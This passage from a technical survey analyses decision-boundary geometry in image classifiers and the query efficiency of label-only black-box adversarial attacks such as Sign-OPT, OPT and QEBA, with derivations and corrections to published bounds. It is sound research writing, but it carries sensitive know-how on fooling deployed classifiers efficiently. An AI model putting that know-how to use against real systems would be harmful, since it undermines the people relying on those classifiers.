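for the boundary with every wrong class that is close enough to matter, where r is the distance to that boundary. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ for L classes, the distance to the nearest boundary point in the subspace is between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times r√(d/m), with r now the minimal distance. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen δ, and approach 1 as m grows. Creases where two wrong classes meet don't violate the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

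The condition is very strict. Even with ζ₂ = 1, it requires κr ≤ 0.002 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, so the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the minimal distance at every point and in every direction. For CIFAR-10 and a 95% guarantee, the limit on κr drops to about 0.0005, and the guaranteed range is loose, from 0.57 to 3.0 times r√(d/m) (by calculation).

The measured distances are much closer to the law than that. Fawzi and colleagues used a search similar to DeepFool on 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image. The table gives the measured distance divided by r√(d/m), as a mean and standard deviation over images. The last column gives the same ratio calculated for an exact plane. This ratio can be slightly above 1 because the average of 1/|Pw| is larger than √(d/m).

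| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Exact plane at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.33 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.14 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

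The means are all within 10% of the law. On MNIST the boundary is slightly closer than a single plane would be, perhaps because the subspace sometimes meets the boundary with another wrong class first. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it is slightly farther away, perhaps because it curves away from the image. On ImageNet the ratios also vary three or four times as much as the random choice of subspace would make them vary if the boundary were flat, so some of the variation must come from differences between the images.

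Fawzi and colleagues take the close match as a sign that κ is small. The theorem doesn't support this inference, because it shows that a small κ is sufficient for the law, not that it is necessary. They found κ too difficult to estimate, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead. These look flat except at creases, but each slice contains a random direction, and random directions mostly miss those in which the boundary curves.

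This test reveals little about curvature in single directions. In the extreme example from the first section, the boundary curves away from the image in one direction, with a curvature of 4/r. If it is flat in all other directions, the best point in a 31-dimensional subspace is at most 1.7% farther away (a factor of √(31/30)), because avoiding the curved direction uses up only one dimension. Four such directions could increase the distance by up to 7%, enough to explain the gap between 1.03 and 1.10 on CIFAR-10, but a mean curvature of only 0.0013/r, spread evenly over all directions, would explain it equally well (all by calculation).

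### The same test by success rate

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with success rates instead of distances. It used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit ε. If the boundary is a plane, an attack confined to m random dimensions succeeds when r√(d/m) ≤ ε. The success rate should therefore depend only on ε√(m/d), and plotting it against this quantity should give the same curve for every m.

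The curves almost coincided for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For ImageNet, the attack ran on 10,000 validation images and could change only a random subset of the pixel values. Some standard step sizes left the perturbations well short of the limit ε, so getting its full benefit took some care.

The flat model also passed a version of the test with a different exponent. If ε limits the change in each pixel value instead of the Euclidean length, the most an attacker can change w·x is ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the m available coordinates. That sum is on average m/d of the sum over all d coordinates, so success should depend on εm/d, without the square root. The curves again almost coincided. Predicting both exponents correctly is stronger evidence for the model than fitting a single curve. Still, the success rate over thousands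 of images can match the prediction even when individual images deviate widely from the model.

These networks are all older convolutional designs. Paiton and colleagues didn't repeat this test in their 2026 measurements, because they looked for the closest directions instead of random ones.

### Errors in Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image. The component of this noise along w is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is a plane, the label changes when this component exceeds r. The error rate is then μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for r gives

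r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, for example, implies a boundary at distance 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. So a network that correctly classifies 99% of images with fairly strong noise should still have errors very close to the original image, even without an unusual boundary shape. Franceschi (2018) derives the same √d scaling, up to constants, for linear classifiers with random weights in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, and reports that the bounds predict the noise robustness of deep image networks well.

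To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the boundary is a plane, the nearest error is 2.33σ away. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, on noisy images, and adversarially, and ImageNet Inception v3 networks trained with and without noisy images. Most points in their plots are close to the line predicted for a plane. But each point is a median over 50 images, and they capped the PGD perturbations at length 1, so the plots show little about individual images or distant boundaries.

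Their two worked examples fit less well. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, they report that 0.21% of the noisy copies were labelled "frog", and that a plane would put the boundary at 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for this rate, and 0.081 would fit a rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. PGD found an error at 0.159, which is 1.4 times the predicted distance if that is 0.115, or 2 times if it is 0.081. For a picture of a panda at σ = 0.08, the rate of "miniature poodle" labels implied a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack succeeded at 0.189. However, an untargeted attack found the label "indri" at only 0.024. By the same formula, about 38% of the noisy copies would cross a plane at that distance, but they don't report the actual share.

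The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, with errors farther away than its error rate under noise implied. PGD may have missed closer errors, or several wrong classes may contribute to the error rate. By calculation, nine mutually perpendicular planes at the same distance would together produce a 1% error rate at r = 3.06σ, 31% farther than a single plane with the same error rate. This would fit the greater variety of wrong labels that Paiton and colleagues found around images after adversarial training, but none of these studies tested the explanation.

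The relationship did not hold on MNIST. An adversarially trained network resisted small changes to each pixel but was less accurate under noise than a normally trained one (78.2% compared with 96.9% at σ = 0.3). Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its input, which turns pixels black or white and makes the boundary far from linear.

Part of the relationship between error rate and distance holds for any boundary if distances are measured from the noisy copies instead of the original image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Only a flat boundary reaches this limit. The measured distances for all five networks came close to it, which suggests that their error regions resemble half-spaces at this scale. The true distances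 may be further below the limit, because PGD can only overestimate them.

The noise test is also a weak check for curvature in only a few directions. The boundary in the earlier example curves away from the image at 4/r in one direction and is flat in the others. At a noise level where a plane would give 1% errors, this boundary gives about 0.4%, and the formula overestimates its distance by about 14% (by calculation). That would be hard to notice in plots of medians.

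### One perturbation for many images

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) compare how well flat and curved boundaries can explain why a short universal perturbation v changes the labels of most images. For simplicity, they assume that every image has the same minimal distance to the boundary, and they use that distance as the unit of length.

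In the flat model, each image has its own plane. If the normals of these planes all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a random vector v in that subspace has a component of about |v|/√m along each normal, so a length of around √m is enough to reach most of the planes. The theorem also covers normals with only a fraction 1 − ξ of their length in the subspace. It guarantees a vector no longer than √(em)/(δ(1 − ξ)) such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images.

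This works well for a linear classifier with L classes, whose normals span only L − 1 dimensions. In deep networks the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the guaranteed length is too large to explain the short universal perturbations that attackers find. The choice between adding and subtracting is also a problem, because a universal perturbation must have a fixed sign. A plane lies on one side of the image, so v and −v can't both cross it. With one plane per image, random vectors would on average change at most half the labels.

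The curved model removes both obstacles. Suppose the boundary bends towards the image with curvature κ along v, which is at right angles to the normal. A plane would never be reached in this direction, but the curved boundary is reached when ½κ|v|² = r, so at a length of √(2r/κ), and −v works just as well. If many images share such directions, one vector can change the labels of them all. The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends towards most images in most directions. It guarantees a universal perturbation of length at most

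√(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ.

(Their quadratic formula omits the usual factor of ½, so their κ is half the ordinary curvature, and the second term is the √(2r/κ) above with r = 1.)

A test on LeNet with CIFAR-10 used the shared curved directions from 100 training images. Random vectors from this subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to change the labels of most images. An earlier algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace built from the leading normals did worse. A flat model with several planes per image could in principle also allow a rate above one half, but the comparison between the two subspaces favours the curved model.

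The fooling rate alone doesn't prove that curvature is responsible, because the subspace could be effective for another reason. Better evidence comes from slices of the boundary along universal perturbations that the earlier algorithm had found without using curvature. In these slices, the boundary was strongly curved towards the image for both LeNet and CaffeNet (an ImageNet network), whereas it was nearly flat in slices along random directions.

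LeNet on CIFAR-10 also appears in the table above, where its boundary looks like a plane to within 10%. The two results are compatible because the curvature needed to explain the universal perturbations is modest. If random noise needs a length of about √d·r = 55r, a curvature of about 0.017/r is enough to bring the boundary to a fifth of that distance, or 11r. This curvature is roughly eight times the most generous limit in the 2016 theorem for m = d/100, but by calculation it shifts the boundary by less than 1% of r over a sideways move of length r. A boundary can therefore be too curved for the flat model to explain universal perturbations and still be flat enough, in the same directions, for an attacker making short moves near the closest boundary point.

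## Estimating the normal from labels when the boundary is flat

From here on, we assume the boundary is an exact hyperplane. The attacker has found one boundary point and wants to estimate the plane's normal. Every label near that point is evidence about the same normal, so the attacker can pool the labels. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to the input dimension.

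### Adding up labelled probes

Put the boundary point at the origin and let w point towards the wrongly labelled side. The basic estimator has four steps:

1. Draw N probes η₁, …, η_N, each with d independent Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation σ.
2. Query the label at the end of each probe. Set ρᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and ρᵢ = −1 if it is correct.
3. Average the weighted probes: μ̄ = (1/N) Σ ρᵢηᵢ.
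4. Scale μ̄ to length one. The result is ŵ.

Rahmati and colleagues use this version. Chen and colleagues draw the probes from a sphere instead. The choice makes almost no difference in high dimensions, because Gaussian probes there all have nearly the same length.

To see why the average points along w, split each probe into a part along the normal and a tangent part, ηᵢ = aᵢw + bᵢ. On a plane the label depends only on the sign of aᵢ, so the weighted probe is

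ρᵢηᵢ = |aᵢ| w + ρᵢbᵢ.

The first term always points along w and has average length σ√(2/π), about 0.80σ. The second term averages to zero because the tangent part bᵢ is independent of aᵢ and as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one.

Rahmati and colleagues get the same result from a lemma about truncated Gaussians. If a plane through the centre of a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ cuts it in half, the mean of the half on w's side points along Σw. The probes with a wrong label are a sample from this half. Those with the correct label come from the mirror-image half, so the attacker can multiply them by −1 and include them in the average. If all coordinates are independent and have the same variance, Σw points along w. If the attacker instead chooses a Σ that favours some directions over others, the average generally tilts away from w.

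### How accurate the estimate is

The average has a length of about 0.80σ along w. In each tangent direction it also has a random component with standard deviation σ/√N. There are d − 1 of these components, and together they have a length of about σ√((d − 1)/N). Dividing this by 0.80σ gives the tangent of the angle between ŵ and w, so the alignment is about

1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2N)).

| Probes N | Alignment, CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Alignment, ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
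|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

These values are calculated from the formula, and random sampling changes them only slightly. Even at N = 100, the component along w typically varies by about 8% from one batch to the next.

Xu and colleagues proved a very similar result for mutually perpendicular probes. With N such probes, the mean squared alignment is (2(N − 1)/π + 1)/d. For ImageNet, the two formulas agree to within about 2% up to N = 10,000. They differ more as N approaches d, because independent probes start to overlap. At N = d, perpendicular probes give an alignment of 0.80, and independent probes give 0.62.

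A flat boundary makes one-bit answers usable, but the number of probes needed still depends on d. Reaching an alignment of 0.5 takes about 1,600 probes for CIFAR-10 and 79,000 for ImageNet.

Getting only one bit per query increases the number of probes needed much less than the dimension does. If the classifier returned the exact value of w·ηᵢ and the attacker used it as the weight, the alignment would be 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/N). Reaching the same alignment with labels takes only π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many probes. Exact values would still have a big advantage, because the attacker could solve for w with d of them.

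Averaging also needs far fewer samples than guessing directions and keeping the best one. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of m random vectors with entries ±1 has an alignment of at least ζ with a given direction if m ≥ −(ln δ)exp(Cdζ²), for some constant C ≥ 1. On CIFAR-10, with ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and C = 1, the bound is 1.5 × 10¹³ vectors (they print 1.5¹³, which is only about 200). That many vectors is sufficient but not necessary, and a normal approximation puts the number needed at about 47 million. Averaging reaches the same alignment with about 49 labelled probes.

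### The finite-sample bound

Rahmati and colleagues also bound the error of the average for a finite number of queries. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ̄ − μ| ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2λ log(1/δ)/N),

where μ is the true mean, R is the covariance matrix of a weighted probe and λ is its largest eigenvalue. For probes with σ = 1, Tr(R) is d − 2/π. Their appendix puts λ at no more than 1 − 2/π, but this is the variance along w, and in every tangent direction it is 1. The slip barely matters, because the first term dominates for images.

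For ImageNet with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 12.3, while μ has length 0.80. An error that large could turn the estimate in any direction, so the bound guarantees nothing about ŵ. The bound starts to constrain the direction at about 240,000 queries (by calculation), when the actual alignment is already 0.71.

Almost all of the error is perpendicular to w, so it makes μ̄ much longer but hardly reduces the component along w, which is the component an attacker uses. The bound is so pessimistic about direction because it limits only the length of the error, which allows for an error pointing directly opposite to w.

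### When the boundary point is slightly off

Binary search leaves the point slightly on the wrong side, so one label comes up more often than the other. If 90% of the probes get the wrong label, the attacker is mostly adding up random vectors. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from each ρᵢ before using it to weight the probe. They prove that this reduces the variance when the average label is more than roughly 1/√N from zero.

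If the boundary is a plane, a 90/10 split means that the point is 1.28σ from it. To reach the same alignment as with an even split, the attacker then needs 5.2 times as many probes without the correction and 1.9 times as many with it. The remaining increase occurs because fewer probes cross the boundary when the point is away from it.

### Why a poor estimate still helps

With 1,000 probes on ImageNet, the estimated normal is 86 degrees from the true one. The estimate is still useful because the attacker can combine it with the direction they already have.

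Let the current boundary point be at distance r_t from the image, and the plane at distance r. The cosine between the current direction and w is then r/r_t. Take the part of ŵ perpendicular to the current direction, and let c be the cosine between that part and w. In the two-dimensional plane through the image, the boundary point and ŵ, the decision boundary is a straight line. The part of w in this plane has components r/r_t and c. The formula for subspaces used earlier then gives the distance to the nearest point on the line:

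(r/r_new)² = (r/r_t)² + c².

Any nonzero c brings the attacker closer to the image. The new point is the foot of a perpendicular from the image, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the image to the current boundary point. A binary search along half of that circle finds it.

For example, if the attacker is at distance 10r and c = 0.065, the new distance is 8.4r. The less exact search in Chen and colleagues' loop ends only slightly farther away, at about 8.6r, if its first step along ŵ is as long as the current distance.

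Rahmati and colleagues step from the image along ŵ alone, which does worse here because it reaches the plane at a distance of r/0.065 = 15.4r, farther away than before. They suggest averaging new estimates with earlier ones, which is essential on a flat boundary unless each batch is large enough to give a better direction than the current one by itself.

### The query law for a hyperplane

These gains add up over many small batches. Write s for (r/r_t)², which rises from almost 0 at a distant start to 1 at the nearest boundary point. Suppose the attacker draws the probes at right angles to the current direction. The labels then depend only on the part of w perpendicular to it, which has length √(1 − s). For N well below d, the squared alignment of the estimate with that part is about 2N/(πd), so

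c² ≈ (1 − s) · 2N/(πd).

Each batch therefore reduces the remaining gap, 1 − s, by the fraction 2N/(πd). After Q probes in total,

(r/r_Q)² ≈ 1 − (1 − (r/r₀)²) exp(−2Q/(πd)).

On ImageNet, an attacker who starts far away gets to about 3.5 times the minimal distance after 20,000 probes. The law doesn't count the queries spent on searching. One 26-query binary search per batch of 200 probes would add 13% to the number of queries.

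When the boundary is a plane, it hardly matters how the attacker divides the budget into rounds. A single batch of 20,000 probes ends at 3.6r, compared with 3.5r for many rounds. Any substantial advantage of many rounds must therefore come from curvature.

Could a cleverer way of using the labels do much better? A counting argument limits how much. Each answer near a single plane is one of two labels, so after Q queries an attacker can have reached at most 2^Q different final directions. For any one of them to have an alignment of at least A with w, w must lie in a cap around that direction, and such a cap covers less than about (1 − A²)^((d−1)/2) of the sphere. If w is equally likely to point anywhere, the attacker can't reliably end up closer than about

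r/√(1 − 2^(−2Q/d)).

The table compares this limit with the query law for a distant start. All figures are calculations.

| Probes Q | CIFAR-10, query law | ImageNet, query law | ImageNet, limit for any label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3r | 15.4r | 10.4r |
| 5,000 | 1.2r | 6.9r | 4.7r |
| 20,000 | 1.01r | 3.5r | 2.4r |
| 100,000 | 1.00r | 1.7r | 1.3r |

When Q is well below d, simple averaging uses about 2.2 times the minimum possible number of queries. To reduce the number of queries by more than this factor on a flat boundary, an attacker needs prior information about the direction of w, for example that it lies mostly in a known subspace.

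### Measuring changes in distance

Attacks that search over directions estimate a different gradient, that of g(v), the distance to the boundary along direction v. In the attack of Cheng and colleagues, known as OPT, the attacker draws a random Gaussian vector u and calculates

((g(v + βu) − g(v))/β) u,

with β = 0.005. They average this over 20 random vectors and move v against the result, choosing the step size by a line search.

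Finding each value of g takes many labels. Cheng and colleagues start from the previous distance and move outwards or inwards in steps of 1% until the label changes, then halve the interval until it is short enough. If one step brackets the boundary, this takes, by calculation, 9 queries for an accuracy of one part in 10,000 and 16 for one part in a million. The distances must be measured this accurately because the attacker subtracts two nearly equal distances and divides the difference by a small number.

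Since g(v) = r/cos(v, w) on a hyperplane, g falls fastest along the component of w perpendicular to v. The probes in the previous section on the query law also estimate this vector, so both families of attacks use the same direction when the boundary is flat.

### One query for the sign

*Sign-OPT* replaces the measured difference with its sign, which takes only one query. The attacker applies the one-query test described earlier to the direction v + εu, where a correct label at distance g(v) gives +1 and a wrong one gives −1. They multiply each vector u by its sign, add up the results (200 by default), and move v against the sum. They then measure g once for the updated v.

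For small ε, each of these queries probes from the current boundary point at right angles to the current direction. The alignment formula therefore applies almost unchanged, and the query law does too if the line search finds the best step size.

The queried points all lie on a sphere around the image. Near the best direction, this sphere touches even a flat boundary from the correctly labelled side, so almost every query returns the correct label unless ε is very small. The convergence theorem in *Sign-OPT* therefore uses an ε proportional to 1/(dT), where T is the number of rounds.

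On a plane, a measured difference is as useful as 1.57 signs, as calculated above, but takes between 9 and 16 queries. Signs should therefore need about 6 to 10 times fewer queries for the same alignment. This is close to the reported saving of 5 to 10 times over earlier attacks, though the match may be partly luck, since the attacks also use queries for line searches and real boundaries are curved.

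On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, Sign-OPT reached an average distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT, which was still at 4.27 after 160,000. A more controlled comparison used ZO-SignSGD, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the estimated gradient. Replacing its binary searches with one-query signs, and changing nothing else, also reduced the number of queries.

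Sign-OPT still did better than this improved ZO-SignSGD, and the flat model predicts an advantage here too. If N is well below d, each coordinate of the average is mostly noise, and rounding it to ±1 multiplies the alignment by about 0.80. Recovering the lost alignment takes 1.57 times as many probes (by calculation).

A more elaborate estimator gave results very similar to those of simple averaging. It looks for the shortest vector z that agrees with every observed sign by a fixed margin, which is the problem a support vector machine solves. The similarity is expected with 200 probes in 3,072 dimensions, because the probes are almost perpendicular to one another and the shortest vector that satisfies all the constraints is therefore close to their signed sum.

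Sign-OPT and Chen and colleagues' attack also performed similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' attack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended at a smaller distance. *Sign-OPT* explains that Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient from one point, which gives a larger variance than using two. When the boundary is flat, this difference mostly disappears, because both attacks query one new label per probe and compare it with a boundary point they have already found.

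A better explanation may be that Chen and colleagues' probes also have a component along the current direction, which affects the label but gives no information about which way to turn. This component reduces the gain per probe by a further factor of 1 − s, which has a negligible effect at 10r but halves the gain at 1.4r. That would give Sign-OPT an advantage late in an attack, though the experiments don't isolate this effect.

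### Convergence guarantees

For OPT, Cheng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of g falls to δ² within O(d/δ²) rounds. Each evaluation of g requires a binary search, which multiplies the number of queries by O(log(1/δ)). The theorem assumes that the gradient of g is Lipschitz continuous (changes at a limited rate), β is O(δ/d), and the error in each value of g is O(βδ²).

On a hyperplane, the smoothness assumption holds as long as v is not close to parallel to the plane, but the constants hidden in the rate can be large. At a distance of 10r, the second derivative of g in the direction of w is about 2,000 times its value at the minimum (by calculation), so the guarantee is weakest at the start of an attack.

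The theorem for Sign-OPT assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, and that the noise in the gradient estimate is symmetric with a single peak. After T rounds with N probes each, the expected length of the gradient is then of order

√d/√T + d/√N.

The proof in the appendix ends with d/T as the first term instead. The second term is the more serious problem, because more rounds don't reduce it. Bringing it below δ requires N of order d²/δ². Multiplied by the number of rounds, this gives a total of order d³/δ⁴ queries, which is far worse than the guarantee for OPT. In the experiments, however, Sign-OPT needed far fewer queries than OPT.

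The bound is loose because the proof limits the chance that each coordinate of the estimate has the wrong sign. With 200 probes on CIFAR-10 and a normal whose coordinates are all equal in magnitude, about 58% of the signs should be correct, by calculation. That is little better than chance for any one coordinate, but it corresponds to an alignment of 0.20 with the normal, and the attacker gets a new estimate of that quality in every round.

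Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges on a two-class problem when the attacker knows the exact gradient. If the step size at iteration t is the current distance divided by t^q, with q between ½ and 1, the gap between 1 and the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the normal shrinks at least as fast as t^(q−1). This supports their choice of step size but doesn't give the number of queries needed. A separate theorem covers only the expected value of the estimated normal. When the boundary is a plane, that expected value points exactly along w, however few probes each batch contains.

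In 2025 Xu and colleagues added momentum to the Sign-OPT estimator and claimed a rate of 1/T² for the gap between the distance reached and the optimum. Such rates are standard for smooth convex functions. But g, the distance to the boundary in direction v, doesn't depend on the length of v, and a convex function with that property must be constant. The guarantee therefore can't cover the whole search, though it may describe the final stage, where g is bowl-shaped around the best direction.

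Momentum also does not remove the dependence on dimension. The momentum method's speed of convergence is set by a parameter proportional to the square of the mean squared alignment, and the mean squared alignment is about 2N/(πd) for N probes. In the usual form of such bounds, the number of rounds needed for a fixed accuracy then grows like d/N, so the total number of queries grows like d.

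## What curvature does to the estimate and to the next step

When the boundary is curved, the labels around a boundary point are no longer all consistent with a single plane. This weakens the estimate of the normal, to a degree that depends mainly on the average of the principal curvatures. Curvature also causes even a perfectly estimated normal to point away from the nearest boundary point, and this effect depends mainly on the largest principal curvature.

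### Even and odd parts of the boundary

As before, put the boundary point at the origin, let w point towards the wrongly labelled side, and split each probe into η = aw + b, where b is tangent to the boundary. Let h(b) be the height of the boundary above its tangent plane, positive where the boundary bends away from the image. (Curvatures in this section have the same sign.) The label is wrong when a > h(b). Averaging over Gaussian probes gives an expected weighted probe of

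σ√(2/π) · E[exp(−h(b)²/(2σ²))] w − E[(2Φ(h(b)/σ) − 1) b].

The first term is the signal. Its length is 0.80σ when the boundary is a plane, and any departure from the plane makes it shorter. The second term is tangent to the boundary, so it turns the estimate away from w.

If h is even, meaning that h(b) = h(−b), the contributions of b and −b to the second term cancel. The paraboloid used to define the principal curvatures is even, so ordinary curvature, however strong, weakens the signal without changing the direction of the expected estimate.

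Only the odd part of h, such as a cubic term, can tilt the expected estimate. If this part is small, the tilt equals the average slope of h over the probes, so the attacker in effect estimates the average normal of the patch the probes cover. At a crease between two planes, the expected estimate is about halfway between their normals. On a smooth boundary, the tilt is about ½ℓ² times the rate at which the mean curvature changes along the surface, where ℓ = σ√d is the probe radius. For probes of length 0.1, the mean curvature would have to change by 3.5 per unit of distance to tilt the estimate by one degree (by calculation). With 1,000 probes on ImageNet, random error alone puts the estimate 86 degrees from w, so a bias of this size would hardly matter.

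*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies this estimator in a latent space, where each point encodes an image. The same analysis holds there, but h also includes any bending from the mapping of latent points to images.

### Mean curvature unbalances the labels

For a paraboloid with mean curvature κ̄, the average of h(b) is ½σ²(d − 1)κ̄. In units of σ, this is

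s ≈ ½σ(d − 1)κ̄.

If the principal curvatures are all similar, h is nearly the same for every probe. On ImageNet, h typically varies by 0.4% of its average. The labels are then the same as for a flat boundary at a distance of sσ from the centre of the probes.

The factor d − 1 makes even a small mean curvature important. For a 224×224 colour image and probes of length 0.1, σ is 0.00026, and s reaches 1 at a mean curvature of about 0.05. A sphere of radius 19 has that curvature, yet about 84% of the labels agree. The surplus labels are correct if the boundary bends away from the image, as Paiton and colleagues found it tends to do in normally trained networks, and wrong if it bends towards the image.

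A shift of sσ multiplies the signal by exp(−s²/2). The random error stays the same, so reaching the same alignment takes exp(s²) times as many probes, or 2.7 times as many at s = 1.

Strong curvature weakens the estimate far less when it averages to zero. Suppose half of the principal curvatures are +κ and the other half −κ. The labels then split evenly, and the signal weakens only because h varies from probe to probe. With probes of length 0.1, curvatures of about ±14 in every direction would double the number of queries, as would a mean curvature of just 0.043. A single curved direction matters even less, since a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in the others shifts the boundary by only 0.013σ on average. All of these figures are calculated.

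### Subtracting the average label

The correction for unbalanced labels that Chen and colleagues use, with ρ̄ as the average label, changes the estimate to

(1/(N − 1)) Σ (ρᵢ − ρ̄) ηᵢ.

The probes have a mean of zero, so the correction leaves the expected estimate unchanged. It multiplies the variance of the random error by about 1 − ρ̄². At s = 1, the average label has magnitude 0.68, so this factor is 0.53. The attacker then needs 2.7 × 0.53 ≈ 1.45 times as many probes as on a plane.

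| Shift s | Labels that agree | Probes needed, simple sum | Probes needed, average label subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.7 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8,100 | 44 |

These are calculated values for large batches, relative to an even split. The simple-sum column also follows from a formula that *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derived for probes centred off the boundary and used to adapt Chen's attack to classifiers that give random answers.

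The variance theorem of Chen and colleagues has an error. In the printed formula for large batches, the correction removes a fraction 4ρ̄² of the variance. At s = 1 this would be 186%, leaving a negative variance. The proof in their appendix uses labels 0 and 1, while the theorem uses −1 and +1, and converting between them removes the factor of 4. The corrected fraction is ρ̄², which agrees with the table.

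### The theorem on bias

Chen and colleagues also bound how far the expected estimate can turn away from w. Let S be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. They assume that the gradient of S is Lipschitz continuous near the boundary point, so that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. Write K for L divided by the length of the gradient at the boundary point. The cosine between the expected estimate and w is then at least

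1 − (9/8)(Kℓd)².

As the probe radius ℓ goes to zero, the expected estimate converges to the true normal. K is at least as large as every principal curvature and can be much larger, because it also covers gradient changes unrelated to the boundary's shape. In a ReLU network, or where two wrong classes tie, the gradient jumps, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

The proof divides the probes into three zones. If a probe's component along w is larger than ½Kℓ², the label must be wrong, and if it is below −½Kℓ², the label must be correct. Between these limits, the label depends on the boundary's shape. The proof allows that all the probes in this middle zone could push the estimate in the same direction.

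Random probes in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they can't do this. With K = 1/r_t and the radius that Chen and colleagues use, ℓ = r_t/d, the theorem guarantees nothing on ImageNet. But only about one probe in 970 falls in the middle zone, and even if those probes' labels were chosen to do the most harm, they could tilt the expected estimate by only about 0.06 degrees (by calculation).

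*QEBA* (2020) has a more informative bound, which covers the expected alignment itself. For mutually perpendicular probes in d dimensions, curvature multiplies the alignment by a factor of at least

2(1 − (Kℓ/2)²)^((d−1)/2) − 1.

The bound is close to 2 exp(−K²ℓ²d/8) − 1. On a sphere of curvature K, the signal shrinks by a factor of exp(−s²/2), which is the same exponential. The bound is lower because it assumes that every label in the middle zone is misleading, whereas on a sphere half of them are.

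The two bounds limit the probe radius very differently. For ImageNet and probes of length 0.1, the bound of Chen and colleagues gives no guarantee once K exceeds 0.00006, and the bound in *QEBA* gives none once K exceeds 0.06. So curvature requires the probes to shrink in proportion to 1/√d, rather than 1/d, as the dimension d grows.

### Choosing the probe radius

If curvature were the only concern, shorter probes would always be better. But a binary search stops slightly off the boundary, and this offset matters more for short probes. Suppose it leaves the point a perpendicular distance x inside the wrongly labelled region. The total shift, in units of σ, is then

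½σ(d − 1)κ̄ − x/σ.

The first term grows with the probe size and the second shrinks. If the boundary bends away from the image, they cancel at a probe radius of about √(2x/κ̄), where the labels split evenly and the signal returns to nearly full strength. If it bends towards the image, κ̄ is negative and the two terms add, with their sum smallest at the same radius, √(2x/|κ̄|).

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) uses labels to reconstruct what a network has learned about a class. It extends the cosine bound of Chen and colleagues to points off the boundary. The error in the extended bound has one term proportional to x²/ℓ² and another proportional to K²ℓ², so the bound describes the same trade-off for the worst case.

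Chen and colleagues link the radius to the tolerance of the binary search. For Euclidean distance, they stop the search once the interval has shrunk to a fraction d^(−3/2) of its starting length. With their radius of r_t/d, the remaining offset is then at most about one σ, whatever the dimension. If their correction is used, this offset raises the number of queries needed by at most about 45%. The tight tolerance itself adds few queries, because the number of binary-search steps grows only with the logarithm of d.

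In practice, a wide range of radii would work. For an ImageNet boundary point at distance 10, with a mean curvature of 0.05 and the largest offset this tolerance allows, the calculated range is about 0.00013 to 0.05. Any probe radius in that range keeps the extra queries to 10% or less if the attacker subtracts the average label. The rule of Chen and colleagues gives 0.00007, just below this range. Rounding pixel values can raise the lower limit considerably.

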